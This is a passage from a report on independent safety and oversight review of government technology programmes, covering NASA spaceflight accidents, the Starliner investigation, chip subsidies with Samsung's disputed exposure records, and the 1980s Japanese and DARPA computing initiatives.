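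Critics of accounts like these often object that hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and Vaughan took this objection seriously. The temperature evidence was mixed, because Thiokol's own charts included a flight at 75°F on which gas had also got past a seal. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad, but the ice had nothing to do with the accident. If Challenger had flown safely, both warnings would have looked too cautious. NASA might rarely have flown if it had stopped for every warning of that quality.

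The O-ring warning withstands this objection because the engineers put it in writing the night before the Challenger launch, with a specific temperature limit. They also had better evidence than they used. Their charts showed only the flights with damaged seals, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

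In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the pre-launch data to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was about 13 percent at 31°F, the temperature forecast for the launch, and about 2 percent at 60°F. The replacement orbiter cost about $1.7 billion, so waiting for warmer weather was worth nearly $190 million, not counting the crew's lives. The 31°F estimate extrapolates well below the temperature of the coldest earlier flight and could be badly off. Even a tenth of the $190 million would have justified waiting a few days.

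### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and knocked a hole in the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas flowed through the hole and the shuttle broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA was again working to a deadline. It had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. Foam had been falling off the shuttle's external tanks since the first flight, although the design did not allow it. In October 2002 a piece of foam struck a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia. Managers did not classify the October strike as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged them to resolve it, and the foam did not delay the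 next launch, in November.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing from military cameras and telescopes, and all three failed. The manager who chaired the mission team asked who had a formal requirement for the images, could not find anyone, and had the inquiry stopped. The same manager was due to help run the next launch, which a serious finding would have delayed. The engineers needed the pictures to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The investigation board later observed that they had been required to prove this, when the usual rule was that somebody had to prove the shuttle safe.

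The images might have saved the crew. The board found that if NASA had recognised the damage within the first week, it could have hurried another shuttle, Atlantis, into orbit before Columbia's crew ran out of breathable air. The rescue would have been dangerous and might have failed.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found "vestiges of a once robust systems safety program", although it had expected a vigorous safety organisation after Challenger. The headquarters office of the 1980s still existed, but it mostly set policy. The shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety work, so the people who checked the programme depended on it for their budgets. Warwick, reporting the board's findings in *Flight International*, wrote that NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s.

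Hindsight complicates this case too, because foam was one worry among many. NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and a reviewer would have needed some way to rank these risks. Still, the engineers asking for pictures were not asking NASA to ground the fleet or change the mission much, and a false alarm would have done little harm.

### An independent technical authority

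Warwick reported that the board had no confidence that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. The board therefore wanted certain decisions to be made outside the programme, which board member Stephen Turcotte said "should not be deciding its own margins".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would own the shuttle's technical standards. According to the list of powers reproduced by Spaceflight Now, only this body could grant waivers. It would also analyse hazards, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The power to classify anomalies addressed a problem from October 2002, when the managers who would have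 faced a delay also decided how to classify the foam loss.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked for a detailed plan before the next flight and annual progress reports to Congress. NASA set up the authority, and according to SpaceRef, an outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. Seven of the group's members added a much more critical view of NASA's leadership and habits.

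The shuttle returned to flight on 26 July 2005, just under 30 months after the accident. Foam came off the tank again on that flight, and NASA waited almost another year before the next launch.

NASA soon changed the arrangement, giving technical authority to senior engineers, safety officials and doctors at its field centres instead of a separate body. Their funding comes from outside the programmes they check, and they can take a disagreement up to the administrator. This improves on 1986 and 2003 because a dissenting engineer now has a formal route around the programme manager, but it still depends on someone being willing to keep appealing.

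### Starliner

After the shuttle retired in 2011, the United States had to buy seats to the space station from Russia. NASA paid SpaceX and Boeing to develop capsules that would end this dependence, and wanted both to succeed so that it would never rely on one supplier. SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner had thruster failures on uncrewed tests in 2019 and 2022, and NASA accepted the risk of further failures when it put a crew on board.

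Starliner took off on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it neared the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward to dock. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA then spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and arguing over whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule. In September it brought Starliner back without a crew. One more thruster failed on the way down. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) recounts the investigation report's finding that losing the one remaining backup would have killed a crew.

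NASA chartered an investigation team in February 2025, received its report that November and released it on 19 February 2026. None of the three root causes the team named was a broken part:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract and did not know the spacecraft well enough to certify it. (NASASpaceflight (2026) quotes the phrase "limited-touch acquisition and management posture".)
- Boeing's systems engineering had let thrusters operate outside the conditions they had qualified for.
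- The commercial crew programme wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted more risk.

Schedule pressure built up because the launch date kept slipping a little at a time. Over the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within half a year of a planned launch date, according to The Space Review. There was never enough time before the next target for work that needed a year. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Central Florida Public Media (2026). In the arguments over the crew's return, some interviewees again felt that they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe.

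Much of this would have been familiar to the Columbia board, but the result was different. Engineers could not get a photograph in 2003, but in 2024 they got months of tests, and NASA decided not to bring the crew home on Starliner. The reforms probably deserve some credit, and so does having a second supplier. The wish for two suppliers had helped put a crew on a doubtful capsule, but having two also made Starliner much easier to reject, because Crew Dragon could bring the astronauts home.

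NASA also repeated its earlier mistake in classifying incidents. It did not declare the thruster failures a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" at the time, though either label would have clarified who was in charge of the decisions that followed. It formally declared a Type A mishap, its most serious class, 20 months later. That class covers the loss of the shuttles, but also any accident that causes more than $2 million of damage, so it is a poor measure of how close the crew came to dying.

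The investigators were less independent than the Rogers Commission, because NASA appointed them and Boeing could direct some of the redactions. The published version blacks out many details of the thrusters and helium leaks. The report is still harsh, and Isaacman publicly accepted its criticism of NASA's leadership, which was easier because he had not been in charge during the flight.

The team made 61 recommendations, according to Byrne (2026), a reporter for American public radio. Aviation Week's *Boeing, NASA Eye Starliner Uncrewed Return To Flight In December* (2026) reported that in September 2026 NASA and Boeing were aiming for an uncrewed cargo flight in late December or January. Astronauts will not fly on Starliner until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026). The gap between crewed Starliner launches will be at least 43 months, longer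 than the gap after either shuttle accident, although nobody died on Starliner. NASA can wait because Crew Dragon is flying regularly.

### The safety panel and the return to the Moon

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, operated throughout the shuttle years but did not prevent the loss of Challenger or Columbia. After the Columbia board questioned its influence, all its members resigned in September 2003, and NASA appointed new ones. The panel's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025) cites a 2005 law that strengthened its legal position by requiring it to report every year to Congress as well as to the NASA administrator. The panel also holds quarterly public meetings, though the list of minutes on NASA's *ASAP Minutes from Public Meetings* page stops at February 2024.

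| Question | Shuttle safety staff in 2003 | Technical authority the Columbia board wanted | Safety panel in 2026 | Starliner investigation team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | NASA, with much of the money from the shuttle programme | NASA headquarters | NASA | NASA |
| What may it see? | Programme data, though it had little influence over how managers used them | All hazard and waiver records | Briefings, operations and staff | Programme records and 66 interviews |
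| Does it report before the decision? | Yes | Yes | Often | No, though before the next crewed flight |
| Can it stop or delay? | Rarely in practice | Yes, by refusing a waiver or finding a shuttle unready | No | No |
| May it publish? | No | Through annual NASA reports to Congress | Yes | Yes, through NASA and with redactions |

The panel relies heavily on information from NASA, and the Starliner mission shows the limits of that. In February 2025 the panel commended the agency's handling of the mission, Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. By December it was criticising the failure to declare a mishap, and in its next annual report, which NASA released on 25 February 2026, it recommended that the agency require prompt declarations of mishaps. It also wants NASA to stop using fixed-price service contracts for spacecraft that are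 still in development, according to SpaceQ, a Canadian space news site. Under those contracts the government buys transport and has less right to inspect the vehicle.

In the same annual report, the panel asked NASA to re-examine Artemis III, then planned as the first American Moon landing since 1972. Isaacman turned that flight into a rehearsal in Earth orbit. The panel welcomed the change, but it's hard to know how much its request contributed, because the landers were far from ready anyway. Artemis II carried a crew around the Moon and back in April 2026.

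Artemis IV is now due to make the first landing, in 2028. Isaacman wants it to happen before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China lands its own astronauts. In October 2026 the panel announced that it would formally recommend re-examining this mission too, as Smith reported in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). The landers must refuel in orbit, which nobody has yet done with the super-cold propellants they use. Panel member and former astronaut Charlie Precourt said filling one lander would take 22 launches; Elon Musk of SpaceX replied that it would take six to eight.

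Precourt also raised a concern about testing. NASA requires one uncrewed landing, after which the lander must restart its engine, but it does not require the lander to take off and return to lunar orbit, as it will have to do to bring the astronauts home. The engineers who wanted another uncrewed Soyuz in 1967 made much the same argument for trying the whole flight without a crew first. They lost a vote inside the design bureau, and nobody outside heard about it. The panel raised its concern in public about two years before the planned landing, while NASA can still add a test, though it is free to decline.

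### The Long March crash at Xichang

China's space programme disclosed much less about its worst known launch accident. On 15 February 1996, local time, the first Long March 3B rocket veered off course within seconds of leaving Xichang, in Sichuan, and crashed near a village about 22 seconds after lift-off. It was carrying an American-built communications satellite, Intelsat 708. The Chinese authorities reported six deaths and 57 injuries. Some foreigners who saw the damage suspected that the toll was far higher, but no outside body investigated it.

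The cause of the crash did get an outside review, because China was selling launches abroad and insurers would not cover the next Western satellite on a Long March without one. A committee of Western engineers, led by an executive of Space Systems/Loral, which had built the lost satellite, examined the Chinese findings in spring 1996. Chinese investigators had traced the crash to a fault in one part of the guidance platform. The committee doubted that this fault explained the flight data and urged them to look at another part, where they later found the failure.

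The insurers had no official role in Chinese spaceflight but had more leverage than NASA's panel has ever had, because commercial customers would not launch without insurance. They used that leverage to protect satellites and had no similar reason to find out how many villagers had died. The Long March 3B flew again in August 1997, after 18 months, about as long as the Soviet gap after Soyuz 1.

Few programmes are likely to get that kind of help again. The American government decided that the committee had, without the necessary export licence, given China technical assistance that could improve its missiles. In 2002 Loral agreed to pay a $14 million penalty.

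## Government chip programmes, 1976 to 2026

A badly run chip plant can harm people for years before anyone notices, whereas a faulty rocket usually fails within minutes and in front of witnesses. Most of the harm comes from the solvents, acids and toxic gases that workers handle and from the waste that leaves the site. A worker may develop cancer a decade after exposure, when the production line has changed, so a safety reviewer depends on old records of which chemicals the plant used and where. The company that holds those records has commercial reasons to keep them secret, and a government that sees chips as vital to national security may want secrecy too.

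### The VLSI project and Sematech

Japan's VLSI ("very large-scale integration") project ran from 1976 to 1980. VLSI means packing many transistors onto one chip. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry persuaded five competing companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) to do joint research so that they could catch up with American firms, and it paid roughly two-fifths of the cost. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies led the world market for memory chips.

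American chip and computer companies formed Sematech, a research consortium meant to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing, in August 1987. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for SEMATECH* (1987) examined the case for federal funding before Congress decided whether to provide it. Congress then provided $100 million in each of the first two years through the Department of Defense. The 14 member companies had to cover at least half of an annual budget of about $200 million, according to GAO, the congressional auditor now called the Government Accountability Office.

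The companies ran Sematech, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency represented the government. Congress also created an advisory council to oversee the federal role. Nearly two years after Congress authorised the money, GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) found that the council still had no members, because the Department of Defense had not finished processing applications and security clearances. Sematech worried that the council might duplicate the work of another committee.

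That left GAO as the main outside reviewer. It was independent by most of the tests in this report, since Congress paid for it and it published its findings. But Congress had asked it to assess Sematech's progress each year, and its reviews were programme audits, which were not designed to establish whether chipmaking was making anyone ill. GAO's *Assessment of the Financial Audit for SEMATECH's Activities in 1990* (1992) checked the private auditor's work and noted that Sematech had not disclosed payments to a former chief operating officer. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) concluded that such an alliance could improve an industry's technological position while protecting the government's interest in good management, but GAO was unsure whether anyone could repeat the success.

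### Samsung's workplace reports

In 2007 Hwang Yu-mi, who had worked at Samsung Electronics' chip plant in Giheung, South Korea, died of leukaemia at 22. Her father, Hwang Sang-ki, became a leader of Banollim, a group that campaigns for the health of semiconductor workers. Other workers and families applied for state compensation for industrial illness. Some sued after the authorities rejected their claims, and the courts ruled in their favour in some cases, as Cheolsoo Lee and colleagues recount in a review of the dispute.

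To win compensation, a worker must link an illness to conditions at a particular workplace, often many years earlier. The most useful document for this is the work environment measurement report. Every six months, the employer measures its workers' exposure to each hazardous substance and sends the results to the local labour office. The labour ministry therefore has a long record of exposure, although the employer produced it.

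Sick workers had trouble getting such information even before chip secrecy became a national issue. An Associated Press investigation found that South Korean officials had repeatedly withheld data on toxins after Samsung asked them to, in compensation cases involving at least ten former workers at its chip and display plants. The labour ministry responded by promising to look for negligence in its own handling of the requests (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *South Korea to review toxins data disclosure process*).

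In 2018 Banollim asked for the 1994 to 2015 reports on Giheung and other plants. This time the labour ministry agreed to release them. Samsung objected that the names of departments and processes, and the locations of individual work areas, would reveal trade secrets. In April 2018 a panel of semiconductor experts at the industry ministry found that a competitor could work out "national core technology" from the reports. The law uses this term for technologies whose leak abroad could seriously damage national security or the economy.

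The industry ministry's job is to promote industries such as chipmaking. Unlike the US Atomic Energy Commission, it was not also responsible for safety. However, its finding helped Samsung stop the ministry responsible for safety from publishing what it knew.

In July 2018 the Central Administrative Appeals Commission, which hears objections to government decisions, partly agreed with Samsung and withheld the process measured, the name of the department or process, the purpose of each chemical, the amount handled each month and the location of the work. Without the location, a measurement is much weaker evidence. A worker might learn that the plant had recorded benzene but be unable to show that it was measured in the room where she worked.

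Two lawsuits followed. Samsung sued the labour ministry and largely won, first in August 2019 and again at the Suwon High Court in May 2020. According to Ki-min Lee's *Samsung Electronics Work Environment Report Is a Trade Secret*, the High Court said that the reports would let a reader infer the plant's layout, capacity and degree of automation. It also noted that Samsung already showed the results to its workers, that the hazards and measured values were open to disclosure, and that exposure at the plants had so far appeared below the legal limits.

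Banollim sued the appeals commission. It lost at first, but an appeals court ruled that some of the withheld entries, including the process, the department and the location of the work, would not reveal secrets. Both sides appealed, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in April 2021, as Choi reported in *Supreme Court Partially Rules in Favor of Banollim's Lawsuit*. Two appeals courts had thus reached different conclusions about much the same kinds of information. The industry ministry's panel had probably drawn the boundary of national core technology too widely, but Banollim needed about three years of litigation to establish this, a long time for someone with leukaemia to wait.

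Samsung and Banollim settled their long dispute over compensation in November 2018, and Samsung apologised. The argument over the reports continued, because compensating people who were already ill did not give current workers any information about what they were breathing.

### The 2019 secrecy rule

In August 2019, while these cases were in the courts, the National Assembly added Article 9-2 to the law, forbidding state agencies and public institutions to disclose information on national core technology. The wording appears in *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An agency may make an exception if disclosure is unlikely to harm national security or the economy, but it must first ask interested parties for their opinions, get the consent of the industry minister and the head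 of the relevant ministry, and refer the case to a committee.

The industry minister chairs that committee, which has up to 25 members, including senior officials, people nominated by an intelligence agency and experts in protecting technology. The act does not reserve a seat for a doctor or a workplace safety specialist, and the test for an exception does not mention health. If the labour ministry finds a danger in a chip plant and the evidence counts as national core technology, the industry minister, who is responsible for the industry's success, can therefore refuse to let the ministry publish it.

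The government has a serious case for secrecy. Chips are central to the South Korean economy, and in July 2019 Japan restricted exports of chemicals that the country's chipmakers needed. In *산업기술보호법 개정안의 내용과 그 의미* (2024), the law firm Shin & Kim counts 96 cases between 2018 and 2022 in which the authorities caught people taking protected industrial technology abroad. A rival with a good set of floor plans, chemical quantities and process names might save years of experiments. An industry source quoted by Ki-min Lee said companies already give compensation claimants the measurements and the names of the hazards.

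Even so, the industry minister need not make the final decision. A court or an independent panel could let a claimant's doctor read the full report under a duty of confidentiality, and publish a version without the sensitive details. Espionage cases show that companies need protection from thieves and competitors, but a patient who wants to know about one room in a factory presents a different problem.

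Campaigners also worried about Article 14(8), which bans people who legitimately receive protected information, for example during a lawsuit, from using it for any other purpose. A family that obtained a report for a compensation claim might fear prosecution for giving it to a journalist. Banollim and other groups challenged the new rules in the Constitutional Court in March 2020. The court dismissed the complaint in June 2023 without deciding whether the secrecy rule was constitutional. It held that the secrecy rule harmed nobody until an agency refused a particular request, and that Article 14(8) did not apply to the complainants.

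Open Net Korea's *The Court's Decision to Dismiss the Constitutional Complaint* (2024), a statement by the campaigners, criticises that reasoning but welcomes the court's explanation, made when considering a related clause, that information is no longer confidential once the government has released it under the freedom-of-information law. According to the statement, conservative members proposed the bill containing the secrecy rule, and every party voted for it. When campaigners complained, members of two other parties said they had not realised what was in it, and in February 2020 fifteen members promised to have it corrected. Instead, in 2022 the Assembly passed another law, on strategic industries, which the campaigners say extended the same restrictions.

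The secrecy article was still in the act after a revision in February 2024, according to the contents list published by KLRI (2024), the Korean institute that translates the country's laws. Later changes have focused on stopping leaks. The Assembly raised the penalties in December 2024, and Asia Economy's *Fines Up to 6.5 Billion Won for Overseas Leakage* put the new maximum fine for sending core technology abroad at 6.5 billion won.

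### How strong is the evidence of illness?

In May 2019 a government research institute published a study of workers at six chip companies. The study found a raised risk of diseases of the blood and lymph system but did not confirm that the work had caused them, according to Cheolsoo Lee and colleagues.

A study like this can miss a real effect. Chip plants recruit young, healthy people, who should have less cancer than the general population, so a rate that matches the general population's may hide a problem. Blood cancers are also rare enough that a few cases make a large difference to the results. To confirm a cause, researchers need to know who was exposed to what, which is hard to reconstruct for production lines that closed long ago.

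Campaigners' figures have the opposite weakness. On 25 November 2026 the family of Kim Tae-jin, who had died of blood cancer that August, applied for compensation. Kim had worked for a Samsung subcontractor for 15 years, maintaining machines that grind chip surfaces flat. The campaign group Banollim says he usually wore an ordinary mask rather than a respirator, and that chemical waste sometimes splashed his face or soaked through his suit. It has counted at least 12 blood cancers at the same site, Hwaseong, including nine on the group of lines where Kim worked (최, 2026, *아들에게 '빨리 낫고 제주도 가자' 약속했는데"…삼성 반도체 노동자 유족, 산재신청*, in the Korean news site Pressian).

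Whether 12 is a lot depends on how many people worked there and for how long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people worked at the site for 15 years and that 10 in every 100,000 people of their age develop blood cancer each year:

> expected cases = workers × years × yearly rate = 20,000 × 15 × 0.0001 = 30

On those numbers, 12 cases would not be unusual. But Banollim counts only the people it hears about, so the true total could be much higher. If 2,000 of the workers were on Kim's lines, the expected number of cases there would be three, and the chance of nine or more would be about 0.4 percent. Even that would not be conclusive, because a site has many groups of lines and campaigners draw attention to the worst one.

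Samsung or the government could replace the invented numbers with real ones, and an independent researcher with access to employment, medical and exposure records could then calculate the risk properly. The High Court's point about legal limits would also need checking, because measurements taken every six months could easily miss the short, heavy exposures that maintenance workers like Kim describe.

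The labour ministry still inspects plants. In June 2026 it began checking 25 chip manufacturers after a fluorine leak and a fire at SK hynix, Samsung's main domestic rival, according to 서울신문's *노동부, '불소 누출 사고' SK하이닉스 등 반도체 제조업 점검* (2026). But the inspections followed the accidents, while the government was pressing the industry to grow faster. *반도체산업, 위기에서 슈퍼사이클로* (2026), from the state-funded Korea Development Institute (KDI), describes a special semiconductor law with funding of about 2 trillion won and a committee chaired by the president. 최's *전삼노, '메가특구법'에 "노동자가 소모품인가"…주52시간 예외 철회 촉구* (2026) reports that in August a Samsung union asked the government to drop a plan to exempt research staff in new industrial zones from the 52-hour limit on the working week.

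### The CHIPS Act and its environmental exemption

The United States resumed chipmaking subsidies on a much larger scale with the $52.7 billion CHIPS Act of 2022. The Commerce Department paid the manufacturing grants as companies reached agreed milestones, and could reclaim the money if they broke their terms. Recipients also had to limit their expansion of advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and the largest had to share unexpectedly high profits with the government.

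Most of these conditions protected taxpayers or national security. The department's inspector general and GAO could examine how the department spent the money, as GAO had examined Sematech. Air, water and workplace safety regulators kept their powers over subsidised plants.

The CHIPS grants also brought in environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. A privately funded chip plant might not need such a study, but a grant could count as a major federal action and trigger one. The agency may still approve a harmful project after describing the harm, but it must publish its reasoning, and opponents can sue if the study is inadequate.

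Companies and their supporters in Congress wanted an exemption. Office of Senator Kelly's *Building Chips in America Act Summary* (2023) argued that each subsidised project would otherwise have to go through NEPA review, and that the exemption would leave the main clean air and clean water laws in place. President Biden signed U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024) on 2 October 2024. As TechSpot explained, a plant could qualify in any one of three ways:

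- Construction began by the end of 2024.
- The federal support was a loan or a loan guarantee.
- Federal funding covered no more than 10 percent of the project's cost.

The argument that NEPA review was duplicative is strongest for plants already under construction. They needed air and water permits anyway, and a study that begins after the foundations are laid comes too late to influence the plant's location or layout. Under the earlier break-even calculation, a review can justify only a short delay if it finds few problems that permitting would miss.

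The other two routes are harder to defend on those grounds, because neither depends on how a plant might affect its neighbours. A $20 billion plant with a $1.5 billion grant would qualify, while a $1 billion plant with a $200 million grant would not, unless construction had started in time. The larger plant would probably use more water and chemicals. A permit also applies to particular discharges, whereas a NEPA study must consider the whole project and compare it with alternatives.

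Opponents questioned the urgency too. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, said the chip projects seemed to be on track without the exemption. More than 100 House Democrats voted against the bill, The Washington Times (2024) reported, although the Senate had passed it unanimously. Harry Manin of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, warned that communities near the plants might now have to rely on promises in companies' contracts with the government. He added that the contracts do not always include such promises, according to Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024).

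NEPA was already a weak form of independent review in these cases because the Commerce Department had to assess the projects it wanted to fund. After the exemption, regulators could still refuse permits, but the public lost an early, published account of the whole project and a chance to challenge it in court.

### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take a stake of just under 10 percent in the American chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from federal awards that Intel had won but not yet received, including $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

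The deal made the government a shareholder in a company it was funding. If a month's stoppage to fix a chemical leak cut Intel's value by, say, $500 million, the government's shares would lose about $50 million. That is a trivial sum in the federal budget, and the officials who enforce environmental law do not work for the Commerce Department. Still, the administration appoints the heads of the federal regulators and would now profit when Intel's plants opened on time. This is a milder version of the conflict of interest inside the Atomic Energy Commission.

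The change to Intel's earlier grants may matter more as a precedent. When Intel announced the deal, it said that the government would give up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid or to share in the resulting profits. These terms were financial, but the change shows why Manin's concern about contracts was reasonable, because the two parties to a contract can agree to change it without the consent of the people living next to the plant. An environmental law is harder to drop because Congress has to vote on it in public.

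### China's Big Fund

China has spent heavily on chips through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The finance ministry and an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank set it up in 2014. Its first president, Ding Wenwu, had run the industry ministry's electronics department, according to the reporter Li Panpan. The fund invested 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, backing companies such as SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

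TechNode's *China's investigation into semiconductor Big Fund continues* (2022) reported that the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Communist Party's anti-corruption watchdog, announced on 30 July 2022 that it was investigating Ding. It also investigated several others linked to the fund. South China Morning Post's *China's state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal* noted that the authorities gave few details beyond "serious violations of discipline and laws", a phrase that usually means corruption. The party later expelled one of the executives, Lu Jun, over bribery, but had not yet disclosed the results of the inquiries into Ding and two others, according to the South China Morning Post.

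The best-known conviction, from the wider crackdown on the chip industry, was that of Zhao Weiguo, former chairman of the conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup. In May 2025 he received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve for corruption and embezzlement (Caixin Global, *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption*, 2025). Courts usually commute such sentences to long prison terms.

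China's anti-corruption watchdog has much more power over individuals than GAO or an American inspector general. Fear of investigation may deter executives from taking bribes, and an honest fund is less likely to pay for a plant that exists mainly to enrich its owners. But an official who takes no bribes could still fund a plant that poisons its workers, and anti-corruption investigators would have no reason to look into it.

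The table compares it with the other reviewers in this section.

| Question | GAO on Sematech | South Korea's labour ministry | NEPA review of a CHIPS plant | China's party watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | Congress | The government, separately from the industry ministry | The Commerce Department, which also awards the grants | The Communist Party |
| What may it see? | Accounts and research progress | Employers' exposure reports and the plants themselves | The company's plans | Evidence of misconduct by officials and executives |
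| Does it report before the decision? | No, it reported yearly on work under way | Rarely, since exposure reports describe plants already running | Yes, unless construction has begun | No |
| Can it stop or delay? | No, though Congress could cut the money | Yes, it can order dangerous work to stop | Only if a court finds the study inadequate | It can remove people but does not review plants |
| May it publish? | Yes | Not core technology, unless the industry minister consents | Yes | It chooses what to announce |

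The inquiries changed who ran the Big Fund more than how it worked. Ding's replacement, Zhang Xin, also came from the industry ministry, according to TechNode's *Zhang Xin to head up China's semiconductor Big Fund* (2023). In May 2024 the government launched a third round almost as large as the first two combined. Fortune (2024) linked this round to recent successes by Chinese chipmakers and to tighter American export controls, neither of which had much to do with whether the fund had become better at judging its projects.

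## National computing programmes, 1982 to 2026

Japan and the United States ran the first national race to build artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Officials and outside experts reviewed both programmes, and later reviewed national supercomputers. Some were blunt about money, speed and scientific merit, but reviewers paid much less attention to harm, even though the American programme was designing machines to help fight wars.

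### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had run the VLSI chip project, set up a research institute called ICOT to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Engineers distinguished the first four generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to VLSI chips. The fifth would also work differently. A conventional program is a list of instructions that a processor carries out in order. In logic programming, the approach ICOT chose, the programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine deduces what follows. Given the facts that Hanako is Ken's mother and Ken is Yui's father, and a rule defining grandmothers, the machine would deduce that Hanako is Yui's grandmother. ICOT wanted a thousand processors to together make at least 100 million such deductions a second.

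MITI also wanted prestige. In *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, Kahaner (1993) relays the official account that Japan had caught up with foreign computer makers and now meant to contribute original science. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) recalled expecting the project to refute accusations that Japan only exploited imported knowledge.

The planners met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981, and social impact was one of the subjects they studied. Once the work began, the formal checks were about progress. ICOT divided the project into three stages. According to its own history, *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, it planned each stage at the end of the previous one, with a budget that depended on what the researchers had achieved. MITI also had to negotiate funding with the finance ministry every year. The project ran for 11 years instead of 10,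 to leave time for evaluation and improvements. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

For the final evaluation, ICOT invited foreign researchers to a closed workshop at a Tokyo hotel on 3 June 1992. Ten of them each had ten minutes to give their views. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) described the guests as scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, and named Kazuhiro Fuchi, the head of the research centre under evaluation, as chairman. A working group appointed by MITI also took part, and the Japanese evaluators were to use the visitors' comments in their final report.

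Shapiro, one of the ten speakers, had designed a programming language that influenced ICOT's own. He compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, in which a "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project and urged the officials to keep ICOT open. He then offered similar praise and made a similar appeal.

Most of the guests thought the special hardware mattered less than the software, and some called the investment in it a mistake. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the project an "outstanding success" as science, but conceded that an economist would have to call it a total failure so far. Another evaluator complained in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance with fixed phases and milestones. MITI paid for two more years, mainly to move the software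 onto ordinary computers.

These reviewers had the expertise to judge the work and were frank about its commercial failure. But most had built their careers on logic programming, and they were judging whether it had a future.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Alarm about Japan helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, win money for its own programme. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over the first five years. It chose three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders of an aircraft carrier group manage a battle. The needs of these applications would "pull" research on vision, speech, reasoning and chips.

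DARPA argued that existing military computers were too rigid, and it wanted machines that could adapt on the spot. In a recent example it gave, a radar was supposed to track any aircraft, however the aircraft moved. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that split in different directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Engineers needed several days to write new software at home and fly it out to the field.

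It listed eight considerations for choosing applications, including military value, usefulness for driving research, and support from all three services. None addressed what might happen if the system made a mistake. The closest was a requirement to test the technology at realistic scale, to avoid surprises when it grew from a laboratory model to a real system. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the people who outlined the applications also wanted ones that would intrigue the armed services.

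DARPA planned for two outside groups to help the programme succeed. A panel under Joshua Lederberg, the president of Rockefeller University, would recommend how the Pentagon could best use machine intelligence. A senior review group from the services, industry and universities would meet DARPA's managers every quarter, so that the programme could draw on the group's "best creative ideas".

The tests were also about performance. Chips would have to meet their specifications, and rival computers would run the same benchmark programs. DARPA proposed mock combat on an instrumented range, with and without the pilot's assistant. This would have caught some dangerous faults, because a pilot who kept getting bad advice would keep losing, but it would have revealed less about how the assistant behaved before a war had clearly started. DARPA wrote that commanders were "particularly concerned" about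 autonomous systems in the transition from peace to hostilities, when the rules on using force can change quickly.

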